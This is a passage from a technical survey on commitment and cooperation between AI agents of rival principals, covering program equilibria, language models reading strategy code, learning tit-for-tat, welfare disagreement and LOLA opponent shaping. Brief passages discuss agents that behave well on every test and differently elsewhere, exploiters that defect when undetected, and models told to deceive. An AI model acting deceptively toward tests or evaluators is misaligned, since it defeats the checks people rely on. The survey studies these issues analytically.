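| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise of 10 percent discouraged leaders at first, but most of them learned to choose large output anyway. Followers who saw a signal of large output chose normal output in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas they would always do so in Bagwell's equilibrium. They mostly trusted the signal, and the leaders learned to rely on that. The experiment is too small to show whether followers randomised as van Damme and Hurkens predict, because few of them saw a signal of normal output.

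An agent that learns from past signals and results would probably develop the same habit, since the signal is usually right, but a rival that works out the equilibrium in advance might not.

### When looking costs something

Reading a rival's code or testing its agent takes effort. Suppose the follower must pay 0.1 to see the leader's output perfectly. If it is sure that the leader has chosen large output, it chooses small output without paying to look. The leader then switches to normal output, as in Bagwell's argument.

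Randomising can help the leader here too. If it chooses normal output 5 percent of the time, the follower is willing to look half the time and otherwise choose small output without looking. The leader then earns 6 from either choice. But this doesn't work in every game. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, including ordinary competition in quantities or prices, a small cost of looking leaves equilibrium payoffs the same as if the leader's action were invisible. Commitment becomes valuable again if the players are not fully rational.

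A principal that publishes its agent's code can't assume that rivals will check whether the agent runs it. As rivals become more certain that it does, they have less reason to check, and the principal gains more by deploying different code.

### Secret instructions

A firm may keep its agent's instructions secret from rivals. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asks whether secret contracts can still work as commitments. In the quantity-setting example from Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner gained by making its manager more aggressive because the rival's manager saw the contract and cut output. If the rival's manager can't see the contract, it goes on making 20 units. The aggressive manager makes 26, and the firm earns 364 instead of 400. The owner does better to reward profit alone, as the rival expects.

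More generally, a secret contract can't change what the rival does, so the owner chooses the best contract given the rival's behaviour. Katz concludes that secret contracts leave the equilibrium outcomes unchanged if two conditions are common knowledge. Some contract must solve the ordinary problems between owner and agent, such as motivating the agent to work, and the owner and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort.

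Katz thinks his conditions will typically fail. When they do, a secret contract can commit the agent as a side effect. Suppose everyone in the industry knows that one firm's manager works hard only if the bonus depends on sales, so the firm's owner has to offer the aggressive contract. If the rival rewards profit alone, its manager expects the first firm to make 28 units and cuts its own output from 20 to 16, without having seen the contract.

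Unlike a human manager, software doesn't need a bonus to work hard. If rivals know that an agent's owner can make it pursue any goal exactly, a secret order to be tough gives them no reason to yield. On this argument, an easily controlled agent with hidden settings is a poor commitment device, and possibly a worse one than a human manager.

An agent known to be hard to control could serve a firm better. Suppose a negotiating model refuses low offers whatever its prompt, and rivals know which model the firm uses. The rivals then have a reason to offer more even though they can't see the prompt. But they must also believe that the firm could not easily have chosen a different model. If the firm could have secretly picked a more flexible model, Katz's argument applies to the choice of model instead of the choice of prompt.

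Katz's argument is about rivals who must act on what they expect. It therefore doesn't apply to the false goals that Kolumbus and Nisan study, because those affect the rival's agent through repeated play.

### Programs that read each other's code

At the other extreme, each agent receives the other's full source code before it acts. A *program equilibrium*, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which principals submit programs that can read each other's code. In the simplest one for the Prisoner's Dilemma, both principals submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both petrol stations submit this program, each earns 2. A station that submits anything else faces a low price from its rival and earns at most 1.

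Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes in other games too. The theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is that the players can get any payoffs achievable with independent strategies, provided each gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

But exact-copy matching is fragile. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explains that a single extra space would break it. So would rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two firms could agree on a text in advance, but this is hard if they write complicated programs independently and at different times.

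A *fair bot* searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two fair bots will cooperate with each other if they search for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both bots cooperate. If it were provable, both bots would find the proof and cooperate, so it would be true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both bots find a proof and cooperate.

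A fair bot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too. A more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, lacks this protection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles an open question about what happens when the two meet. It shows that they must act in opposite ways, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other. Since the fair bot never cooperates with a defector, the trusting program cooperates and gets exploited.

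Proofs of this kind are practical only for simple programs. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

### Simulation without an endless loop

An agent can instead simulate its opponent's program to see what the opponent will do. If two agents do this to each other, each simulation starts another and neither agent ever acts. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with the *ε-grounded fair bot*. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the bot cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

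Suppose two of these bots meet. Let $E$ be the expected number of programs that run before one player reaches a decision, counting its own. There is always at least one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ that program starts a simulation, which faces the same situation again. So

$$E = 1 + (1-\varepsilon)E, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E=\frac1\varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, a decision takes 20 runs on average, and fewer than 1% of decisions take more than 100 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

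To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose a station's program cooperates with probability $x$ against the fair bot. The fair bot then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)x$, and the station earns

$$1+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,x .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, this is largest when $x=1$, where the station earns 2. A program that always defects earns $1+2\varepsilon$, or 1.10 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 cuts that program's earnings to 1.02, but a decision then takes 100 runs.

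The bot resembles tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It responds to what the opponent's code does, regardless of how the code is formatted. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the bot also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a fair bot that relies on proofs, so the two firms don't have to use the same method.

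The method fails with three players if each program simulates both of the others. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, each run starts an average of 1.9 more, so the tenth generation would contain about 600 runs. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many layers of simulation there will be. Each layer receives a shorter part of the sequence. Their programs can then reach any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than it could secure against hostile opponents. Simulation without shared randomness can't reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

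### Seeing part of a program

Bagwell's follower ignored the signal because it was already sure what the leader had done. A program that commits to act on what it reads can't ignore the signal, so it can tolerate more noise. Suppose both petrol stations submit the exact-copy program, but each program misjudges whether the other is a copy with probability $\varepsilon$. Each station then earns $2-\varepsilon$ on average. A station that switches to a program that always defects earns $1+2\varepsilon$, which is less if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3. At an error rate of 10 percent, cooperation earns 1.9 and defection 1.2.

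What a rival can't see matters more than random errors do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its rival but acts differently, the equilibrium outcomes without randomisation are exactly those of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Knowing a great deal about an agent, such as which company trained it, may therefore not be enough to support any cooperation.

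They also simulated populations of eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with partial information about each other. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. When the required probability was 80 percent, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a lower probability needed less information, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs are in the population.

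### Disclosing private information conditionally

Reading an agent's code may not reveal what its principal knows, such as its costs or the most it would pay. This can prevent agreement even when both sides can commit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that may go to war over territory. The first proposes how to divide it, without knowing how strong the second is. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack.

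Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by going to war, and the second country would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak. It then expects 0.7 from war if strong and 0.3 if weak. If the first country thinks the chance that the second is strong is less than two-thirds, its best offer is 0.3. A strong country refuses, and the two fight. Admitting the inspectors would raise the offer only to 0.7, which is no better for the strong country than war, and would expose the weak point.

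DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side's commitment device examine the other's and make its disclosures depend on what it finds. The second country could admit inspectors only if the first had committed not to attack the weak point and to offer a strong opponent 0.8. A strong second country would then get 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the first would get 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it expects from fighting.

They prove that such devices can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. If one player deviates, the others coordinate the punishment by sharing their information with each other but not with the deviator. They also show how to build approximate versions of these devices from programs that simulate each other, extending the ε-grounded approach.

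A buyer's agent could use the same method to reveal its highest acceptable price only to a seller's agent whose code splits the gain. However, the model assumes that players can conceal information but not fake it. A seller can read the buyer's code and still have no way to check what the goods are worth to the buyer.

### Language models as readers

Early tournaments showed how hard it is to write a program that can interpret another program's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected.

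Language models can read code more flexibly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict from code whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involve chance.

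If these errors were random, a 12 percent error rate would be low enough to sustain cooperation in the petrol station example. But a rival could deliberately write code that readers are likely to misjudge. Predicting how a program treats a constant cooperator is also easier than predicting how it treats an opponent that is reading it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After every ten rounds, each model could read its opponent's program and write a new one. The programs could also read the opponent's current code while they ran, but they did this much less later on than at the start. However, a separate model acting as judge classified only 9.9 percent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The models therefore used transparency mainly as a principal would, to choose their next program.

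In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat. Such programs can respond to defection without reading any code, so the experiment may understate how useful code reading would be in a game played only once. Models instructed to deceive did not earn much more than their opponents. In simulated competition between types of model, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could take over a population and persist.

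Glass replaced code with plain English. In his game, one player has 60 units and either splits them equally with another player or keeps everything. Each player's strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents to decide what the first player does. Nine strategies played in both roles against each other and against copies of themselves. A strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first. One that always kept everything came last, because only the strategy that always shared did so with it.

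Players in this game have a strong reason to make their strategies easy to understand. Glass assumes that extra money is worth less to a player who already has more, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. A cooperative player whose document misleads readers can therefore lose a lot. The language model applies each document as written, so nobody can promise to share and then keep the money.

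*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models much less information. It told each model only how similar the other agent's reasoning was to its own, as a percentage, and that both were independently trying to maximise their points. Such signals can lead models to cooperate in a social dilemma played once. A model may cooperate because it expects a similar agent to decide as it does, but the percentage doesn't commit either agent to cooperating. An owner who wanted more points could still replace its agent with one that ignores the signal.

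### What weights, code and prompts reveal

If a firm publishes its agent's weights, a rival can run the agent and see how it would act today. To predict how the agent will act after further learning, the rival also needs the code that updates the weights, settings such as the learning rate, and the data the agent will learn from. Some of that data will come from the rival's own agent.

A rival that reads the few lines of code for a simple algorithm such as exponential weights can work out how it will respond to any history. A language model's prompt is even easier to read, but the same prompt can produce different behaviour in different models. If the agent keeps notes between rounds, its behaviour also depends on those notes. A rival with the prompt, the model's weights and the notes can simulate the agent's next move, but without the weights the rival has to guess how the model will interpret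 the prompt.

Whether a principal should publish all this depends on the agent. In a game of chicken, a firm with a stubborn agent benefits if its rival finds out before choosing its own agent. By publishing, a firm with a mean-based learner may help its rival exploit it, since the strategy that earns more than the Stackelberg value depends on knowing when the learner will switch actions. An agent with no swap regret is safe from such exploitation in the long run, however well its opponents know its code.

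A firm could keep its weights private and let rivals test its agent instead. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the firm could deploy an agent that behaves well on every test and differently elsewhere. Tests can deter this only if the agent can't distinguish them from real play. Publishing the weights lets rivals test the agent in many more situations, but doesn't prove that the firm is running those weights.

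## Learning rules that punish non-cooperation

An agent can also judge its counterpart by the counterpart's actions, without reading any code. In Clifton and Riché's *learning tit-for-tat*, an agent infers from these actions whether its counterpart is learning to cooperate, and punishes it if not. Clifton and Riché wanted an agent that each of two rival principals would choose to deploy if it expected the other to do the same.

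Ordinary tit-for-tat works poorly for agents that don't yet know how to cooperate. Early on, such agents act partly at random to explore, so a low price may be an experiment rather than a defection. An agent using learning tit-for-tat therefore judges how its counterpart is learning instead of reacting to each action. It treats the counterpart as defecting if the counterpart's behaviour doesn't match what a cooperative learner would do at that stage.

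### What counts as cooperation

The agent needs a standard of cooperation. A *welfare function* provides one by scoring each pair of payoffs by how good it is for the two principals together. The simplest is the utilitarian function, which adds the payoffs. A pair of learning algorithms is a *welfare-optimal learning equilibrium* if it is a learning equilibrium and no other pair of algorithms scores higher on the welfare function. Two petrol station agents that always price high meet only the second condition.

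Shah and Marden (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that if a learning algorithm uses only its own player's actions and payoffs, and always leads to the highest total payoff when everyone uses it, then in some game a player gains by switching to another algorithm. In their proof, the player switches by running the same algorithm on false payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, honest players end up cooperating and get 0.5 each. If one player replaces 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01, the highest apparent total is 0.9, where that player defects and the other cooperates. The algorithms settle there, and the player who lied actually gets 0.8.

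Clifton and Riché assume that each agent sees the other's actions and rewards. They call this perhaps their most restrictive assumption, because a principal could gain by misrepresenting its payoffs.

### When agents can verify each other's learning

In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft from 2020, Clifton and Riché start with an easier case, in which each agent can verify at every step whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. Time is divided into blocks, and in each block the agent first learns a policy and then plays it for much longer. If the counterpart followed the algorithm throughout the previous block, the agent learns and plays the cooperative policy. If not, the agent spends one block holding the counterpart's payoff down, then returns to cooperation. The draft offers a proof that two such agents form a learning equilibrium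 and reach at least a local maximum of welfare, provided that their estimates improve fast enough and no early mistake can trap them permanently.

The proof appears to leave out what a defector earns before the punishment starts. A petrol station that undercuts in every other block earns 3 and then 1, an average of 2, which is what it would earn by cooperating. If undercutting earned 3.5 instead of 3, the average would be 2.25 and the station would gain by defecting. Punishing each defection for two blocks instead of one would lower the average to 1.83 and deter the station from undercutting.

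Short punishments have the same weakness in ordinary repeated games. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the threat of permanent punishment sustains cooperation if players value the next round at least half as much as the current one. Tit for tat, which punishes for one round, requires them to value it at least two-thirds as much. Clifton and Riché chose limited punishments because such punishments are more forgiving.

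### Inferring the rule from actions

In the later version, an agent sees its counterpart's actions but not the policy behind them. It maintains four estimates:

1. A cooperative policy for itself, which it trains on the sum of both players' rewards.
2. A punishment policy, which it trains to make the counterpart's reward as low as possible.
3. A model of the counterpart as a cooperative learner.
4. A flexible model, which it fits to the counterpart's recent actions without assuming any goal.

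The agent trains both of its own policies with a neural-network version of Q-learning. For the third estimate, it assumes that the counterpart is using the same method on the same sum of rewards, and that it explores by choosing action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated long-run value of the action. A high temperature $\tau$ makes the choice almost random, and the temperature falls as learning proceeds. The agent doesn't know the counterpart's starting temperature, so it tries several values and keeps the one that best fits the actions it has seen.

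After each episode of 20 rounds, the agent checks how well the two models explain the counterpart's recent actions. If $\pi^C$ and $\pi^D$ are the probabilities that the cooperative and flexible models gave to those actions, it computes the average

$$\Delta = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi^C(a_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi^D(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

A negative value means that the flexible model fits better. To allow for luck, the agent draws many random samples from the same actions, with replacement, and recalculates $\Delta$ for each. It punishes for one episode if more than a share $q$ of these values are negative. (For stability, it also averages the test result over several episodes.)

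Suppose a cooperative learner would by now price high 90 percent of the time, but the counterpart has done so in only 14 of the last 20 rounds. Under the flexible model, the estimated probability of a high price is 70 percent, and $\Delta$ is about −0.15. About 89 percent of the random samples would give a negative value, so an agent with a cutoff of 0.75 would punish, but one with a cutoff of 0.95 would not. If the counterpart kept pricing high 70 percent of the time for 100 rounds, more than 99 percent of samples would be negative and both agents would punish.

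A high cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more defections. Collecting more data reduces both kinds of error, though a defector benefits while the agent waits.

The test can also fail because there is more than one way to cooperate. In one of the experiments, two routes to a target can be equally short, so a counterpart that takes the route the model didn't predict looks like a defector. Clifton and Riché had to adjust the test to treat nearly equal options as equal, and in the earlier draft they reported a fair amount of tuning. Two firms that bought cooperative software from different suppliers might have the same problem on a larger scale.

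### Three opponents

Clifton and Riché tested the algorithm in two games. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 subtracted from each of the petrol stations' payoffs, so mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. In the other, the *Coin Game*, a red and a blue player move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but loses 2 points whenever its opponent picks up a coin of the player's colour. The players do best overall if each collects only its own colour.

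Two learning tit-for-tat agents with a cutoff of 0.95 learned to cooperate in both games. Against a selfish learner, which maximised only its own reward, a tit-for-tat agent kept punishing and did badly itself. In the earlier draft's Prisoner's Dilemma, this pairing ended in mutual defection. The selfish learner never learned that cooperating would end the punishment. The threat is therefore aimed mainly at the selfish learner's principal, who can anticipate the punishment and deploy a different agent.

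The third opponent was an exploiter that knew the cutoff and ran the test on its own behaviour. It acted selfishly whenever it predicted that the test would not detect it, and cooperated otherwise. It too ended up cooperating, apparently because it had few chances to act selfishly without being detected. But this exploiter chose each action without planning ahead, so a more capable one might do better.

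### Short and long deployments

A real rival probably wouldn't know the cutoff. Clifton and Riché therefore had one principal choose a cutoff for its learning tit-for-tat (LTFT) agent while the other chose between LTFT and the exploiter, also with a cutoff. The table gives average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the first principal's payoff listed first.

| Second principal's agent | First principal: LTFT 0.55 | First principal: LTFT 0.75 | First principal: LTFT 0.95 |
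|---|---|---|---|
| LTFT 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.06 |
| LTFT 0.75 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.12, −1.10 |
| LTFT 0.95 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Exploiter 0.55 | −1.03, −1.41 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 |
| Exploiter 0.75 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 |
| Exploiter 0.95 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.41, −0.98 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the first principal uses 0.95, the second does best with the exploiter that expects 0.95. The first would then switch to 0.55, which catches this exploiter. The second would respond with a learning tit-for-tat agent at 0.55, and the first would go back to 0.95.

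In the only equilibrium, the first principal uses 0.95 with probability 0.88 and 0.55 otherwise. The second uses learning tit-for-tat at 0.55 with probability 0.88 and the 0.95 exploiter otherwise. They average −1.23 and −1.08, much better than the −2 of mutual defection but worse than the −1 of full cooperation. The exact probabilities are unreliable because the standard errors are as large as 0.1, and several of the differences that determine the probabilities are smaller than that.

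The table also suggests that agents benefit from being more suspicious. Whenever a learning tit-for-tat agent with a cutoff of 0.55 met one with a higher cutoff, the more suspicious agent earned more. This is probably because an agent announces when it is punishing, and its counterpart doesn't retaliate while being punished. This rule stops two agents from punishing each other forever, but it makes false accusations profitable. As described, the algorithm seems to have no defence against a rival that announces one unfounded punishment after another and defects throughout.

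Over longer periods, the choice of cutoff mattered much less. Every pairing eventually reached mutual cooperation, with payoffs within 0.03 of −1 in the final ten episodes. Clifton and Riché define a learning equilibrium using the average payoff over an unlimited future, so early losses don't affect it, but they do matter to an owner who replaces its agent every few thousand rounds. If the market keeps changing and the agents have to keep relearning how to cooperate, these losses may keep recurring.

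### Two ideas of fairness

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game are easy cases in one respect, because both are symmetric and every reasonable welfare function recommends the same outcome. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examine games where this isn't so. Suppose two firms must each adopt one of two technical standards, and neither earns anything unless they adopt the same one. With payoffs from one of their examples:

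| | Second firm adopts A | Second firm adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| First firm adopts A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First firm adopts B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian agent aims for A because its payoffs total 5, compared with 4 for B. An egalitarian agent, which gives priority to whoever gets less, aims for B. A third welfare function, the Nash welfare, is the product of the two payoffs, and it is highest when the firms toss a fair coin between A and B, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

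In the 2021 draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues had agents with different welfare functions play this game repeatedly. The agents used an older method related to learning tit-for-tat, in which learning takes place before deployment. Two utilitarian agents earned 3.97 and 1.01, and two agents that disliked inequality earned 2 each. When a utilitarian agent met an inequality-averse one, both earned 0. The researchers compare such mismatched agents to Schelling's house buyer and seller when each is bound to a different price.

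In that game the agents merely fail to coordinate, but in a modified Coin Game they punish each other. Two players must move onto some coins together to pick them up, and these coins benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also pick up certain other coins alone. Under a utilitarian rule, the players always take the shared coins. Under an inequality-averse rule, the player who gains less should sometimes take a coin alone to reduce the inequality. The utilitarian agent treats this as defection and punishes it, although the other agent is following an impartial rule.

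Stastny and colleagues scored the results from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best outcome by either standard. Agents that shared a standard scored 0.82 or 0.95. When the first player was utilitarian and the second inequality-averse, the score was only 0.12. It was 0.92 when the roles were reversed, presumably because each agent then held the standard that favoured the other. Principals can't count on that arrangement, since each has a reason to choose the standard that favours itself.

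Stastny and colleagues suggest giving an agent several acceptable welfare functions. If the counterpart seems to be following another function on the agent's list, the agent picks again from the list instead of punishing. In the modified Coin Game, making the inequality-averse agent flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the utilitarian agent flexible raised it to 0.91.

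Flexibility is also easy to exploit. Suppose each firm announces which welfare functions it accepts, and the agents choose at random from those that both accept. The draft's results for the standards game include these:

| | Second firm insists on equality | Second firm accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| First firm insists on the higher total | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First firm accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

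These payoffs have the structure of a game of chicken, where insisting corresponds to holding firm. Once the agents are made cooperative, they conflict over what counts as fair instead of over the market.

Experiments with existing agents also suggest that principals can't assume that agents share an idea of fairness. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and agents that calculated the best response from probabilities bargained hard and often refused offers.

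### Same values, different expectations

Agents that agree on a welfare function still face an *equilibrium selection problem*, because several pairs of policies may achieve the same welfare, while combining policies from different pairs may achieve much less. Using the same algorithm doesn't solve this. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents for the standards game with LOLA, an algorithm that takes the other agent's learning into account. Agents from the same training run averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34. Agents from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, because the runs had settled on different ways of sharing the gains.

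Agents may also start with different beliefs, or *priors*, which creates a *prior selection problem*. Suppose a firm in the game of chicken announces that it is bound not to yield. If it is bluffing, it will yield when its rival refuses to. The rival gets 1 by yielding. By refusing, it gets 4 if the announcement is a bluff and 0 if it is true, so it should yield only if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 75 percent. Now suppose the firm can bind itself and assumes that its rival puts this chance at 90 percent. It binds itself, expecting the rival to yield. But the rival puts the chance at 50 percent and refuses, so the deal collapses. If both had known the figure was 50 percent, the firm would have foreseen the refusal and not committed.

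Different beliefs could mislead learning tit-for-tat in a similar way. Two sellers' agents might both aim for the highest joint profit but estimate demand differently. They would then calculate different cooperative prices, and each could mistake the other's price for defection.

Principals could reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on a welfare function and on how their agents should form estimates from data that both can see. They are unlikely to settle every detail in complex environments. For competing sellers, an agreement on how their agents should share profits might also amount to price fixing.

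### Later learners that punish

Before Clifton and Riché's work, *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) proved that a learner resembling tit for tat forms a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games. Its agents, like Clifton and Riché's, see each other's rewards. Researchers have since relaxed some of Clifton and Riché's assumptions, but mostly in small games.

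Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, remove this requirement. Their agent estimates how much the other player values an outcome by imagining itself in that player's position. It adds this estimate to its own value to learn a cooperative policy, and subtracts it to learn a punishing one. It also keeps a running total of how far the other player's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps and then resets the total. The threshold has the same trade-off as Clifton and Riché's cutoff.

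Morri and colleagues' agent taught an ordinary learner to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the best possible total is 6 a round, two copies of a standard algorithm called PPO reached only 2. When the agent played against PPO, the total rose to 5.99, even though both were learning at the same time. A version of the agent that never punished earned 0.7, while PPO earned 3.7.

Punishment helped less when the main difficulty was coordination. In a small grid game where someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, the total was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 when PPO faced the punishing agent, and 18 when it faced the version that never punished. These differences are uncertain, since there were only five runs and the results varied widely.

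Imagining oneself in the other player's position also assumes that both players rank the outcomes the same way, which they don't in the standards game. If each agent gave its estimate of the other's value the same weight as its own, the first firm's agent would value A at 8 and B at 4, while the second's would value A at 2 and B at 4, so each would think its own favourite was best for both firms.

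With more than two agents, it is harder to punish only the one that defected. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lets agents give up some of their own reward to fine each other individually. Each agent learns which of the others' actions hurt it most, sets larger fines for more harmful actions, and fines less often if the fines aren't working. The method increased total rewards in grid games with up to 12 agents, but it depended on recognising defection. In the Coin Game, the total reward fell from 24.6 to almost zero when the researchers replaced the trained detector with an untrained one.

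Tang and colleagues' agents don't need to agree on a welfare function, but each counts whatever harms it most as defection. A seller using this standard might punish a rival for an ordinary price cut. In the main experiments every agent used the same method, so the results don't show whether a principal would gain by deploying a different one.

Pricing agents can also learn to punish without anyone designing them to. In simulations from *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), sellers responded to a price cut with one period of low prices. They then matched each other at gradually higher prices until prices returned to their level before the cut.

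None of these experiments shows that the approach works at scale. Morri and colleagues used two-player matrix games and a grid of 20 squares, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unproven in more complex and realistic settings. Clifton and Riché's test would be especially hard to scale because it requires a model of how a cooperative counterpart would learn. It is unclear what that model would be for a language model agent that changes its behaviour by rewriting its own notes.

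## Agents that influence each other's learning

In learning tit-for-tat, the designer decides in advance which behaviour the agent will punish. An agent can instead work out how its behaviour affects what its rival learns, and act so that the rival learns something more profitable for the agent. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. The seller who led a no-regret learner to charge high prices influenced its rival in much the same way, but with a strategy fixed in advance.

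Shaping a rival's learning works best when the rival simply follows its incentives. If both principals deploy agents that do this, the agents try to influence each other's learning at the same time.

### How LOLA works

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known shaping algorithm, LOLA. Suppose each agent has one parameter, $x$ for the first agent and $y$ for its rival, and their payoffs are $V_1(x,y)$ and $V_2(x,y)$. A naive gradient learner changes $x$ in whichever direction raises $V_1$, as though $y$ would stay the same. A LOLA agent takes three steps:

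1. It predicts the rival's next move, assuming that the rival is a naive learner: $\Delta y = \eta\,\partial V_2/\partial y$. The *opponent learning rate* $\eta$ is the agent's assumption about how far the rival will move.
2. It works out its own payoff after that move. For a small move this is about $V_1 + \Delta y\,\partial V_1/\partial y$.
3. It changes $x$ in the direction that raises this payoff fastest.

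Since $\Delta y$ itself depends on $x$, the slope in step 3 has three terms:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial x}}_{\text{naive}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_1}{\partial x\,\partial y}}_{\text{anticipating}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

The anticipating term allows for where the rival is about to be. The shaping term multiplies how much the agent gains when $y$ rises by how much a higher $x$ strengthens the rival's incentive to raise $y$. (Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipating term, but later versions include it.)

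If the petrol stations' agents each choose only a probability of pricing high, the shaping term is zero. The rival gains exactly 1 by pricing low whatever the first agent does, so there is no incentive to influence. The first agent needs a policy that responds to its rival. Suppose it copies the rival's last price with probability $m$ and otherwise prices low, while the rival prices high with probability $y$ in every round. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, their average profits are

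$$V_1 = 1+(2-m)\,y, \qquad V_2 = 1+(2m-1)\,y.$$

Let $m$ be 1/4 and $y$ be 1/2. The naive term for $m$ is $-1/2$, because copying a high price costs money. The anticipating term is $\eta/2$, because the rival is about to price high less often, which will make copying less expensive. The shaping term is $3.5\eta$, because more copying gives the rival a stronger reason to price high. The total is $4\eta-1/2$, so a LOLA agent starts to copy more if $\eta$ is above 1/8, while a naive learner starts to copy less. Once $m$ exceeds 1/2, the rival earns more by pricing high.

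In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat, while two naive learners ended up defecting. Foerster and colleagues also found that each side gained by switching from naive learning to LOLA, and that an agent that tried to exploit LOLA by looking one level deeper got no further benefit. A pair of LOLA agents may therefore be a learning equilibrium, at least if principals can choose only among gradient methods. LOLA requires the rival's payoffs and either the rival's parameters or an estimate of them based on the rival's actions.

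### Two riders on a tandem

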